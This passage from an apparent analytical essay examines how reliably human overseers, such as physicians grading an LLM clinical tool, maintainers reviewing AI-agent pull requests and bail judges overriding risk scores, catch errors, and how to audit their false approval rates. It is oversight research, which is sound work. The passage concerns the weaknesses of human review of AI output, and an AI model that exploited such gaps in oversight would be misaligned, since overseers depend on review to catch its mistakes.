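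Patients' reports of whether they felt better were a weak test of the physicians' grades. The published reductions imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, yet roughly 96% of the patients who answered said they felt better. Most complaints in primary care clear up whatever the clinician does, and some real errors, such as an unnecessary antibiotic, may do no harm that a patient would notice within eight days.

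The physicians may also have been grading the notes more than the care. They saw only what the clinician had written, and clinicians with the tool wrote more (a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490). Longer rationales impressed the forecasting raters without being more accurate, and a longer note could likewise make the same treatment look better justified.

Korom and colleagues made one comparison between the physicians' verdicts on individual visits and what those patients did next. When a physician judged a medication inappropriate, 7.9% of patients later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% when all the medications were judged appropriate. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients who wanted medicine and didn't get it went elsewhere for it, in which case the lower rate doesn't show that patients did better after inappropriate prescriptions.

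Seeking care elsewhere is a *surrogate outcome*, an early, measurable event that stands in for a later or unobservable one. Here it probably measured satisfaction more than health. The two rates are also hard to reconcile with the study's overall figures, since 3.5% of all patients saw a pharmacist and about 3% went to another clinic. Korom and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weak evidence against the physicians.

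### A randomised trial with the same result

In a later trial of AI Consult designed around patient outcomes, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians graded the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better grade were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan.

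Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public (2026) reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool.

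The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but the failure rate did not halve. Detecting a smaller benefit would take far more people. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's investigators, put the number at about 139,000, according to Michigan Public.

Even this outcome depended partly on physicians' opinions. "Treatment failure" included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions as well as deaths and unresolved symptoms. The six physicians who graded the notes also decided which events counted, without knowing which group each patient was in. Deaths and hospital admissions leave less room for judgment, but there were only 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group.

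The better grades may partly reflect the AI's writing, because the software let clinicians copy its suggestions into their notes. If a clinician pasted in a well-worded treatment plan, the physicians could have graded it highly even if the patient never received the treatment.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 cases. As with the radiologists who overruled an AI, the disagreement doesn't establish which group was right. The panel had time to study the record, but the clinician was with the patient and may have known things that weren't in the notes.

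### Does reading the reasoning expose a wrong answer?

Diagnosis provides a cleaner test than treatment, because a later biopsy or laboratory result can settle what the patient had. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, used past patients with rare blood diseases whose diagnoses had since been confirmed. Each of 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital worked through five cases in stages:

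1. The physician read the admission record and gave a diagnosis.
2. The physician saw ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model and answered again.
3. The physician read the model's step-by-step reasoning and gave a final answer.
4. The true diagnosis appeared, and the physician rated how useful the model's information had been.

The list of ten helped the less experienced physicians, who caught up with the specialists. Adding the reasoning brought no significant further improvement.

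When the right diagnosis was missing from the model's list, the odds that a physician's answer would fail to improve were about 46 times as high as when the list included it. After physicians read the model's reasoning, the odds were about 54 times as high, so the reasoning did not help them recover from a wrong list.

These odds ratios are less dramatic than they look. The plausible range for the first runs from 6 to almost 6,000. Yu and colleagues counted an answer as improved only if the physician reached the correct diagnosis, which was unlikely to come from a list that omitted it. A physician who lacked the correct diagnosis both before and after seeing a wrong list counted as failing to improve, even though the model had not necessarily misled them. The study also had no comparison group that was given more time to think without seeing a list.

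The odds of a negative rating from physicians were about 29 times as high when the model had been wrong. But the physicians gave their ratings after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings show only that physicians find an answer less useful once they know it is wrong. It is unknown whether they had noticed any problem in the reasoning beforehand.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with known diagnoses. Some radiologists worked alone, and others saw one of three outputs from GPT-4: its diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points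 more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help physicians to identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures on wrong diagnoses don't support this well:

| What the radiologist saw | Share who gave the model's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis, with a faulty brief explanation | 30.6% |
| Diagnosis, with faulty step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
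| Five diagnoses, with faulty explanations | 80.0% |

Radiologists who read GPT-4's full reasoning repeated its wrong diagnoses as often as those who read only a brief explanation. Part of the full-reasoning group's advantage probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only an answer. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which every version of the advice was right or every version was wrong.

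The 30% is close to a false approval rate, though some radiologists might have made the same mistake unaided. It also rests on only four of the 20 cases, the ones the step-by-step version got wrong. The result for the list of five is more worrying for anyone who hopes that more explanation leads to more scrutiny, because those radiologists had the longest text to read and were the most likely to repeat the model's leading diagnosis when it was wrong.

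### How far physicians agree

The physicians in the first Penda study often disagreed about the same record. Korom and colleagues had trained them by video, given them worked examples of every score and held regular question sessions. But when two physicians independently judged whether a visit contained an error, kappa was only 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the kind of error. For treatment, where they found errors in about half of visits, this means that two physicians agreed about 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

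Much of this disagreement averages out over thousands of visits, but a hospital that acted on one physician's grade of one record would be relying on a judgment close to chance.

Physicians agree much more when they judge narrower questions. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the ideal answer to each medical question into separate criteria, such as whether the answer calculates a particular risk score. Three physicians each made 1,296 judgments about whether a language model's answers met these criteria. Agreement (kappa) between each physician and a reference based on the other two averaged 0.81.

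The three physicians agreed least on the criteria that required the most judgment. Their kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 on whether the model had correctly applied medical evidence to the particular patient. Writing a checklist also means deciding some of the hard questions in advance, so physicians could agree perfectly on criteria that were wrong about what the patient needed.

As in the forecasting tournaments, average grades seem more trustworthy than single grades. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, asked 37 physicians to score and rank case analyses by several language models. The physicians gave higher ratings to models with higher scores on medical benchmarks, though the gains shrank towards the top. But benchmarks don't measure patient outcomes, and physicians may favor the same textbook answers that score well on benchmarks.

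In *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated AI-written second opinions on 110 published cases. Bokov and colleagues used the ratings to calibrate an AI judge, which then scored 3,040 reports. Any preference the physicians shared for a certain kind of argument could therefore affect all of those scores.

### From a grade to the patient

None of these studies compares blind grades of a model's reasoning, case by case, with what later happened to the same patients. The closest is a review of an earlier version of AI Consult. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians grade 1,469 of its responses from 2024 on criteria that included the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. The physicians judged that 115 responses contained actively harmful recommendations. Clinicians had adopted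 the harmful advice, fully or in part, in 67 of those cases, and follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed as a result.

The physicians may have been too quick to see danger, but 67 cases can't establish that. Even if 4% of such patients came to serious harm, a sample of this size would include none of them about 6% of the time. "Potentially harmful" also describes a risk, and most risky advice causes no harm in any one case.

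The same physicians also reviewed the notes that clinicians had written before consulting the AI. They found safety concerns in 547 notes and rated how likely each was to cause harm. They called harm "guaranteed" in 42 cases, moderately likely in 211 and unlikely in 243. These ratings are forecasts, and an auditor could score them by finding out what happened to the patients whose care didn't change.

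Some of the data for a proper audit should appear soon. The randomised trial's team has promised to release the physicians' scores for its 2,000 graded visits, with the AI's advice and the patients' outcomes, within a year of publication. At a failure rate of 2%, those visits will include only about 40 treatment failures. If half the visits got good grades and half got poor ones, and treatment failed twice as often after the poorly graded visits, an analysis of all 2,000 would still miss the difference about four times in ten.

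An audit based on diagnoses would need far fewer patients, because every case has a right answer and a model can be wrong often enough to test the grader. Yu and colleagues' experiment would have been such an audit if they had asked for the ratings before revealing the diagnosis.

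## Code review: what happens to AI-written changes after approval

An auditor can find plenty of outcomes in software, because approved code stays in use and people notice when it breaks. Many projects also keep a public record of who approved what. On GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop code, anyone who wants to change a project opens a *pull request*, a page that describes the change and shows every line it adds or removes. Automated tests usually run on the new code. People may also do *code review*, in which they comment on the change, ask for revisions or approve it. A *maintainer*, someone with authority over the project, then merges the change into the main code or closes the request.

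Most of the studies below draw on AIDev, a public collection of more than 900,000 pull requests that five AI agents, including OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Devin, had opened by August 2025. Current agents are much more capable, so the failure rates in these studies no longer describe AI-written code accurately. The studies are still useful for measuring how well approval predicts whether a change will later fail.

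### Merges without a recorded verdict

In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) followed 33,596 AI pull requests in popular projects and found that 71.5% were merged. The median decision on Codex pull requests took less than an hour.

Merges of AI-written changes can't all be treated as human approvals. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review, by a person or by software, for 61.4% of the AI pull requests they examined. AI agents alone had reviewed many of the rest, so 84% of the total had no visible human participation in review.

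A missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting. In projects with both AI and human changes, people visibly took part in about the same share of each, 30.1% of the AI changes and 30.8% of the human ones. Their comments differed more. About 26% of human comments on AI changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human changes. Duma and colleagues also counted "lgtm", short for "looks good to me", as a review, so even a recorded review may be very weak evidence that someone checked the change.

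A merge is a decision to accept the code, but an auditor often can't tell whether any person formed an opinion of it. The fix rates below therefore measure a project's whole process, including its automated tests and AI reviewers, more than its individual overseers.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most reported less initial trust in AI-written changes than in human-written ones, yet they described much the same checks for both. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI code. The extra rounds could be due to closer scrutiny or to worse code.

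### What counts as a bad outcome

The clearest sign that a merge was a mistake is a *fix*, a later change that repairs what the first one broke. Maintainers can also *revert* a change, which removes it, or someone may find a security flaw in it. None of these is a perfect measure. A bug that annoys few people may stay in the code for years. A project may also revert working code during a redesign, so Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reverts as a main outcome.

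Some studies count any later edit to the new lines, including many that have nothing to do with mistakes. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) sorted later edits to AI-written lines by purpose and found that only 36% looked like bug fixes.

Small choices in how edits are sorted automatically can also change the results. Rahman and colleagues searched each edit's message for keywords. When they let the program find keywords inside longer words, the share of edits to AI code that it classed as testing or security work rose from 4% to 30%. The keyword "auth", meant to catch work on authentication, also matches "Co-authored-by", a line that AI agents add to their messages.

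Rejected changes are never run, so nobody learns whether they would have worked. This problem, called selective labels, means that a study of merged code can measure the share of approved changes that went wrong, but not the false rejection rate. It also can't measure the false approval rate, which depends on how many faulty changes the reviewers rejected.

### How often merged changes need fixing

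In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged AI changes for 30 days each. For 22.9% of the merges, at least one later change labeled as a fix touched one of the same files. Many of these fixes were unrelated to the original change, so two people judged whether the fix repaired the merged change in a sample of 50 pairs, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest. Only 4.5% of the merges had a fix that repaired the merged change itself. One of the researchers checked a sample of the model's positive verdicts and agreed with 90% of them, which would lower the rate to about 4.1%.

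Half of the fixes came within the first week. The method misses fixes that came after 30 days, touched only other files or were part of a larger change, so the true rate is probably higher.

Over a shared period, 3.7% of merged AI changes and 2.3% of merged human changes had a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI changes, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. In 70% of cases, the agent that wrote the faulty change also opened the fix. Agents may be more likely than people to submit a small repair as a separate pull request, which could explain part of the difference.

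Even if the whole difference is real, it doesn't show that reviewers are worse at judging AI code. Suppose 10% of AI changes and 6% of human changes are faulty, and reviewers catch half of the faulty ones in each group and reject nothing else. Then 5.3% of merged AI changes are faulty, compared with 3.1% of merged human ones. Merged AI changes are 1.7 times as likely to be faulty, although the reviewers have the same false approval rate for both groups.

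*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Bug fixes and other corrections altered or removed AI-written lines at a 46% higher rate than human-written ones, though the plausible range is wide (2% to 108%). Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had altered or removed 4.0% of AI-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. An automated scanner also produced 51% more high-severity security warnings per line for AI-written code, but some may be false alarms.

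When the outcome is any edit at all, the difference between AI and human code mostly disappears. All of these comparisons are within projects:

| Study | Outcome | AI code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fix within 30 days | 62% higher odds |
| Xia and Miller | Line altered or removed by a correction | 46% higher rate |
| Xia and Miller | Line altered or removed for any reason | 11% higher rate, could be chance |
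| Rahman and colleagues | Line altered or removed for any reason | 17% lower rate |

The 17% difference depends on giving every pull request the same weight. If every line counts equally, a few very large pull requests dominate the result (the largest human one added more than 34,000 lines), and the difference shrinks to 9%, which could be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues also found that corrections made up 36% of the edits to AI code, only slightly more than the 33% for human code. This is hard to reconcile with Xia and Miller's 46%. The two studies covered different periods and mixes of agents, and classified edits differently. Rahman and colleagues acknowledged the conflict but didn't test what causes it.

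### Why more review can go with more fixes

If review catches mistakes, changes that get more review should need fewer fixes later. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a weak pattern like this across all the projects together. When an AI change that later needed a fix was paired at random with one that didn't, the change that needed the fix had fewer review items, such as comments, about 62% of the time (counting ties as half).

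Within a single project, the relationship was reversed. Among changes to the same number of files, one with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. A change with ten times as many commits (the separate steps in which a programmer saves work) had 6.1 times the odds.

Helpful review can look harmful because difficult changes attract more comments, go through more revisions and break more often. Suppose a project merges 800 simple changes and 200 hard ones. If reviewed only quickly, 2% of the simple changes and 20% of the hard ones later need a fix. Thorough review halves both rates. Reviewers concentrate on the hard changes, thoroughly reviewing 160 of them but only 80 of the simple ones.

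| | Simple changes | Hard changes | Expected fixes | Share needing a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look | 720 | 40 | 22.4 | 2.9% |
| Thorough review | 80 | 160 | 16.8 | 7.0% |

The changes that get a thorough review need fixes more than twice as often, even though the review halved the risk of each one. Adjusting for the number of files, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did, only partly accounts for differences in risk between changes, because a two-line change to a payment system can be riskier than a rewrite of twenty help pages.

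The pattern across projects has a different weakness because it mixes projects with different habits. One project may discuss every change at length and release slowly, while another merges changes at once and fixes whatever breaks. Fixes will be more common in the project with less review, even if review made no difference in either. So neither the positive nor the negative association measures the effect of review.

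A project could measure the effect of thorough review by randomly choosing which AI-written changes receive it. If thorough review cut the 30-day fix rate from 4.5% to 2.25%, reliably detecting the difference would take about 1,000 changes in each group. Detecting a cut of only a quarter would take about 4,700 in each group. A large company or a group of busy projects could collect that many.

### Projects that merge without review

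For each project, Xia and Miller estimated how much faster AI-written lines changed than human-written lines, then tested whether six features of the project predicted this difference. Only the share of pull requests merged without review had a statistically significant link. For each 10-point rise in that share, the rate at which AI lines changed, relative to human lines, was about 6% higher.

The evidence for this link is weak. The plausible range for the 6% estimate is 0.1% to 12%, and all six features together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller also chose the six features after exploring the data, which makes a borderline result less convincing.

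The link is also only an association. Comparing AI lines with human lines in the same project removes some confounding, since frequent rewriting in a project would affect both. But agents in projects without review may be given different work, such as prototypes that nobody expects to last. The share without review also includes human-written pull requests, so the data don't show that the unreviewed AI changes were the ones people later edited. The outcome was any edit, including improvements. Xia and Miller describe projects that merge AI code without review as having the greatest maintenance burden, but their data don't establish this.

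Research on human-written code has had similar problems. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) lists several studies in which greater participation in reviews, or more experienced reviewers, correlated with fewer defects after release. McIntosh and colleagues produced some of the best-known evidence of this kind, partly from Qt, a toolkit for building applications.

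*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed McIntosh's data on Qt and applied the same methods to Google Chrome. The links between review and later defects changed from one release to the next, and depended heavily on which other variables were in the model. For one version of Qt, adding the review measures to the model raised the share of variation in defects it explained between parts of the program from 61% to 62%. Earlier defects predicted later ones much more reliably. In discussion with Krutauz and colleagues, McIntosh agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

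They also found a likely reason for the original link. Changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files that already had many defects, and those files went on to have more. This confounding made review look more useful than the evidence justified, whereas in the earlier example difficulty made review look harmful, so an auditor can't assume the bias always runs in one direction.

The reanalysis doesn't show that review is useless. The number of comments is a crude measure of how carefully reviewers read the code. Chrome also requires a review of every change, so its data can't show what would happen without review.

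### Predicting trouble from the code itself

An overseer who reads a change has to judge it from the code. Rahman and colleagues trained statistical models to do a similar task, using the words in files that AI pull requests had changed. The models predicted from each file's text at the time of the merge whether anyone would edit it again by the end of 2025. The best models reached an AUROC of about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

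A much simpler model, which used only the file's size and how often it had changed in the previous three months, reached 78%. The word-based model was also poor at finding the lines that would change. Of the lines it ranked in the top tenth of each file, 37% later changed, compared with 30% of lines picked at random and 40% of the longest lines.

As with human forecasters, the past record was more informative than the text. A maintainer who can closely check only a few AI changes might start with those that touch large, frequently edited files. But frequently edited files don't necessarily contain mistakes, and the word-based model only counted words and short phrases, so someone who understands the code may well do better.

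Rahman and colleagues didn't test reviewers' judgment directly by asking them for predictions. A project could do this by having reviewers record, as they approve each change, the probability that it will need a fix within 30 days. With a fix rate of 4.5%, a reviewer who gave every change a 4.5% chance would have an average Brier score of 0.043. Reviewers who scored lower would have shown that they can tell risky approvals from safe ones.

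### Maintainers who rejected code their projects had merged

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study that can be used to check whether maintainers' verdicts are consistent. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents write patches for 500 real problems from open-source projects and automated tests determine whether the patches work. METR hired four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI patches, most of which had passed the tests.

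The maintainers, who were not told where any patch came from, also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of them. With so few patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

Some of the disagreement may come from the set-up, since the maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks, the problems were old, and a project's standards may change. Many of the objections were probably minor, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Still, an overseer's verdict on a single patch seems to depend a good deal on who reviews it and when.

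The 68% doesn't give a false rejection rate, because the original merge was also a human judgment. But researchers could look up which of the merged patches later caused trouble. A larger version of the study could take 100 merged changes that later needed a fix and 100 that didn't, and give them to reviewers who don't know the projects' histories. That would measure false approval and false rejection rates on the same set of changes. The faulty changes would be harder to spot than usual, since each had already passed one review.

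METR adjusted the acceptance rate for AI patches by dividing it by the 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, for instance, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The adjusted rate was roughly half the rate at which AI patches passed the tests, an average gap of 24 percentage points.

The adjustment works only if reviewers never accept bad patches. Suppose they accept 68% of good patches and 20% of bad ones, and half of an AI system's patches are good. They will accept 44% overall, and dividing by 0.68 gives 65%, which overstates the true figure of 50%. The adjustment could also understate the AI's performance. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches and accepted them for that reason, which would raise the 68% and make the AI patches look worse by comparison. METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the 68%.

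### When tests and reviewers disagree

A test runs the code on particular inputs and checks the results. It can miss any fault that its author didn't anticipate, and most tests don't check whether the code is readable. A reviewer can notice both kinds of problem but may misread working code, especially without running it.

The maintainers' stated reasons for rejecting patches in METR's study ranged from poor style to breaking other code or failing to solve the problem. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that many of the rejections were for functional errors. In those cases either the tests or the reviewer must be wrong, and a further test for the supposed fault could show which. METR doesn't report writing such tests, so its study can't show how often the maintainers were right.

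A complaint about code quality is harder to settle, because clumsy code that works may take up maintainers' time for years, or nobody may ever touch it again. But pickiness over details doesn't seem to explain the gap between maintainers' judgments and test results. When METR counted every patch that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable as a success, the AI patches' success rate was still only about half their pass rate on the tests.

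Flawed benchmark tasks probably don't explain most of the maintainers' rejections either. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. Even if the maintainers had rejected every patch for those tasks, most of their rejections would have been for other tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* criticizes the benchmark much more strongly, but partly for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the solutions in training. Contamination inflates a model's score but doesn't make its patches wrong.

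Tests can be badly flawed, however. OpenAI audited a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, with AI agents and experienced engineers and estimated that about 30% of its 731 tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct code because it lacked details that the instructions didn't mention. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. METR found little sign of overly strict tests in its own sample. Maintainers reviewed AI patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and they found an acceptable patch for only one of those problems.

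The maintainers were probably right to object to a good share of the AI patches that had passed, but their verdicts were too inconsistent to be relied on for any single patch. Their objections also don't show that the AI was incapable of the work, because each agent had only one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again.

Outside experiments, many rejections have little to do with whether the code works. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read the records of 353 AI pull requests that maintainers had closed without merging. Only 36% showed a clear failure by the agent, while 31% had workflow reasons, such as duplicating someone else's change, and 33% had no visible reason. Nachuma and Zibran looked at 30 unmerged changes and found that disagreement over design was the most common main problem, with ten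 cases. Seven changes were incomplete, and only two had incorrect code or failing checks as the main problem.

These studies allow a rough guess at the false approval rate for AI code, meaning the share of faulty changes that projects approve. Of every 1,000 AI pull requests, projects merge about 715 and close about 216. If 4.5% of the merged ones need a fix and 36% of the closed ones were failures, projects approved 32 faulty changes and rejected 77, a false approval rate of 29%. If the closures with no visible reason were also failures, the rate would be 18%. If instead three times as many merged changes were faulty as a month of fixes revealed, the 29% would become 56%.

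The figures come from different selections of projects. Automated checks, not people, caught some of the failures. The largest uncertainty is how many faults in merged code nobody has found yet.

### Flaws that surface years later

Some faults take much longer than a month to appear. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical security flaws in code the project had accepted years earlier. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

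A 30-day audit would have scored the original approvals as correct. A simple count of fixes would also weight these flaws the same as a misplaced button, although one of them could do more damage than thousands of ordinary bugs. An auditor interested in rare, serious failures needs a long follow-up and a measure of harm.

AI-assisted searches may now find faults within months that would once have stayed hidden for a decade, so recent code could look worse than old code only because people have searched it harder. A fair audit would compare AI-written and human-written changes from the same months and search both with the same tools.

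## Bail judges who overrule a risk score

Selective labels are as much of a problem in bail courts as in code review, but researchers have found ways to estimate what the people kept in jail would have done if released.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. Many courts give the judge a *risk score*, calculated from facts such as the defendant's criminal record. It predicts how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, both of which researchers call *pretrial misconduct*. The score usually comes with a recommendation to release or detain, which the judge may override. Court records later show whether released defendants committed misconduct, which those kept in jail had no chance to do.

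### What the records leave out

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 people, of whom 96 (12%) commit misconduct. The algorithm would also have released 800 people, but not quite the same ones.

| | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm both release | 700 | 70 |
| Only the judge releases | 100 | 26 |
| Only the algorithm would release | 100 | unknown |
| Both detain | 100 | unknown |

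If the judge had followed the algorithm, there would have been 70 cases of misconduct plus those from the third row. The court's records don't show how many that would be. If the number is 10, the algorithm's rate is 10% and the judge's overrides did harm, but if it is 40, the algorithm's rate is 13.8% and the overrides did good.

The people in the third row may not have behaved like released defendants with the same scores, because the judge may have jailed them for something the score ignores, such as a threat to a witness. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on observed outcomes learns how risky people are after a human has selected them, rather than how risky people are in general. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compared five ways of filling in the missing outcomes and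 found that the choice between them changed a model's predictions more than the choice of model did.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes one way to fill in missing outcomes, which is to assume a bad outcome whenever several decision-makers would consistently have rejected the case. That may be reasonable for training a model, but it can't be used to test the judges, because it assumes they are right whenever they agree to reject a case.

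### Learning from lenient judges

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method called *contraction* that doesn't require guessing. It relies on some judges releasing more people than others. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases.

1. The lenient judge releases 900 people, and 126 of them commit misconduct.
2. The auditor ranks those 900 by risk score and removes the 100 with the highest scores. Their outcomes are on record, and 40 of them committed misconduct.
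3. The remaining 800 people account for 86 cases of misconduct, or 10.8%.
4. The strict judge also released 800 people, and 12% of them committed misconduct.

At the same release rate, the algorithm's choices led to less misconduct than the strict judge's. Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* summarizes the two papers as showing that algorithms can outperform some judges.

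Contraction works only if cases reach the judges roughly at random. Otherwise the lenient judge may have had safer defendants. It also can't test release rates higher than the most lenient judge's. Nobody knows what the 100 people that judge jailed would have done, so the auditor has to assume the algorithm would have jailed them too. Finally, the judge must affect misconduct only through the decision to release or detain, which may not be true if some judges also send people for drug treatment.

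A judge who is lenient overall can still be harsher than other judges on some people. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* describes hypothetical judges who decide whether people were negligent. The judge who finds the most people liable does so for 95% of the negligent and 5% of the careful. The judge who finds the fewest liable does so for 55% of the negligent and 45% of the careful, and so finds careful people liable nine times as often. An auditor therefore can't assume that a lenient judge lets off everyone a strict judge would.

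### An audit of 62 judges

These comparisons of judges with an algorithm didn't show whether judges who can see a score improve on it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied that question in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm, a simple points system, recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release.

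For each case, the judge got a short report with the scores, the recommendation and some information that the algorithm didn't use, such as details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warnings from court staff. Judges usually decided before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. Overseers who can investigate a case might do better than judges with so little time and extra information.

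To estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, Angelova and colleagues needed the misconduct rate among everyone with a score below a given cutoff, including those the judges had jailed. Cases were assigned almost at random within each shift, so the rate could be measured from any judge who released all of these people. Where judges had released most but not all of them, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extended the trend line to a release rate of 100%. For the 84.5% of defendants the algorithm would release, this gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. The researchers repeated this for other cutoffs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate.

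Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate stops leniency from being mistaken for a lack of skill. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but releases more of them, will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm would at that release rate. A judge can do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently. The method also doesn't require judges to be equally lenient with every kind of defendant, as long as the trend across judges is reliable.

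Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges (with a standard error of six percentage points) did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' releases led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, or about 300 extra offences a year. The 90% and 10% estimates are the same in the latest version of the paper, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

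A simpler pattern in the data supports the same conclusion. People released by strict judges committed misconduct at about the same rate as people released by lenient ones, even though the strict judges jailed many more people. If judges jailed the riskiest people first, the lenient judges would have released riskier people, and a larger share of those people would have committed misconduct.

### Were most judges worse than chance?

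The most striking claim in the paper is that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This result is much less stable than the comparison with the algorithm:

| Analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Flexible trend line instead of a straight one | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
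| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |

The random benchmark is what the misconduct rate would be if judges released everybody, which Angelova and colleagues estimate at 14.7%. The rate among the people judges actually released was 15.9%. If both figures are right, the people judges detained would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%, much lower than the rate among those they released.

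That seems too low. When judges released someone against a recommendation to detain, misconduct followed 29% of the time. If the people they jailed on that recommendation would have committed misconduct at the same rate, the rate for all defendants would be about 16%, and the average judge would be about as good as chance instead of worse. The 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so 16% is within the plausible range. The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable because, at the release rates typical of these judges, it depends on the 13.8% rather than the 14.7%.

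### What the better judges did differently

Some judges seemed to have lasting skill. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and performance in the two halves correlated at .64 after they corrected for noise, close to the .70 between seasons for forecasters. Without the correction, the correlation was only about .28, so a court would struggle to tell from a few hundred cases which judges to trust with overrides.

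The same noise affects the comparison of good and bad judges. Angelova and colleagues called a judge "high-skill" if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This definition is generous, so some of the judges in the group probably did worse than the algorithm.

The high-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and weighed the facts in the score in much the same way. Experience, party, gender and a law degree didn't predict skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only significant result among eight characteristics, and it lost significance when all eight were in the model together.

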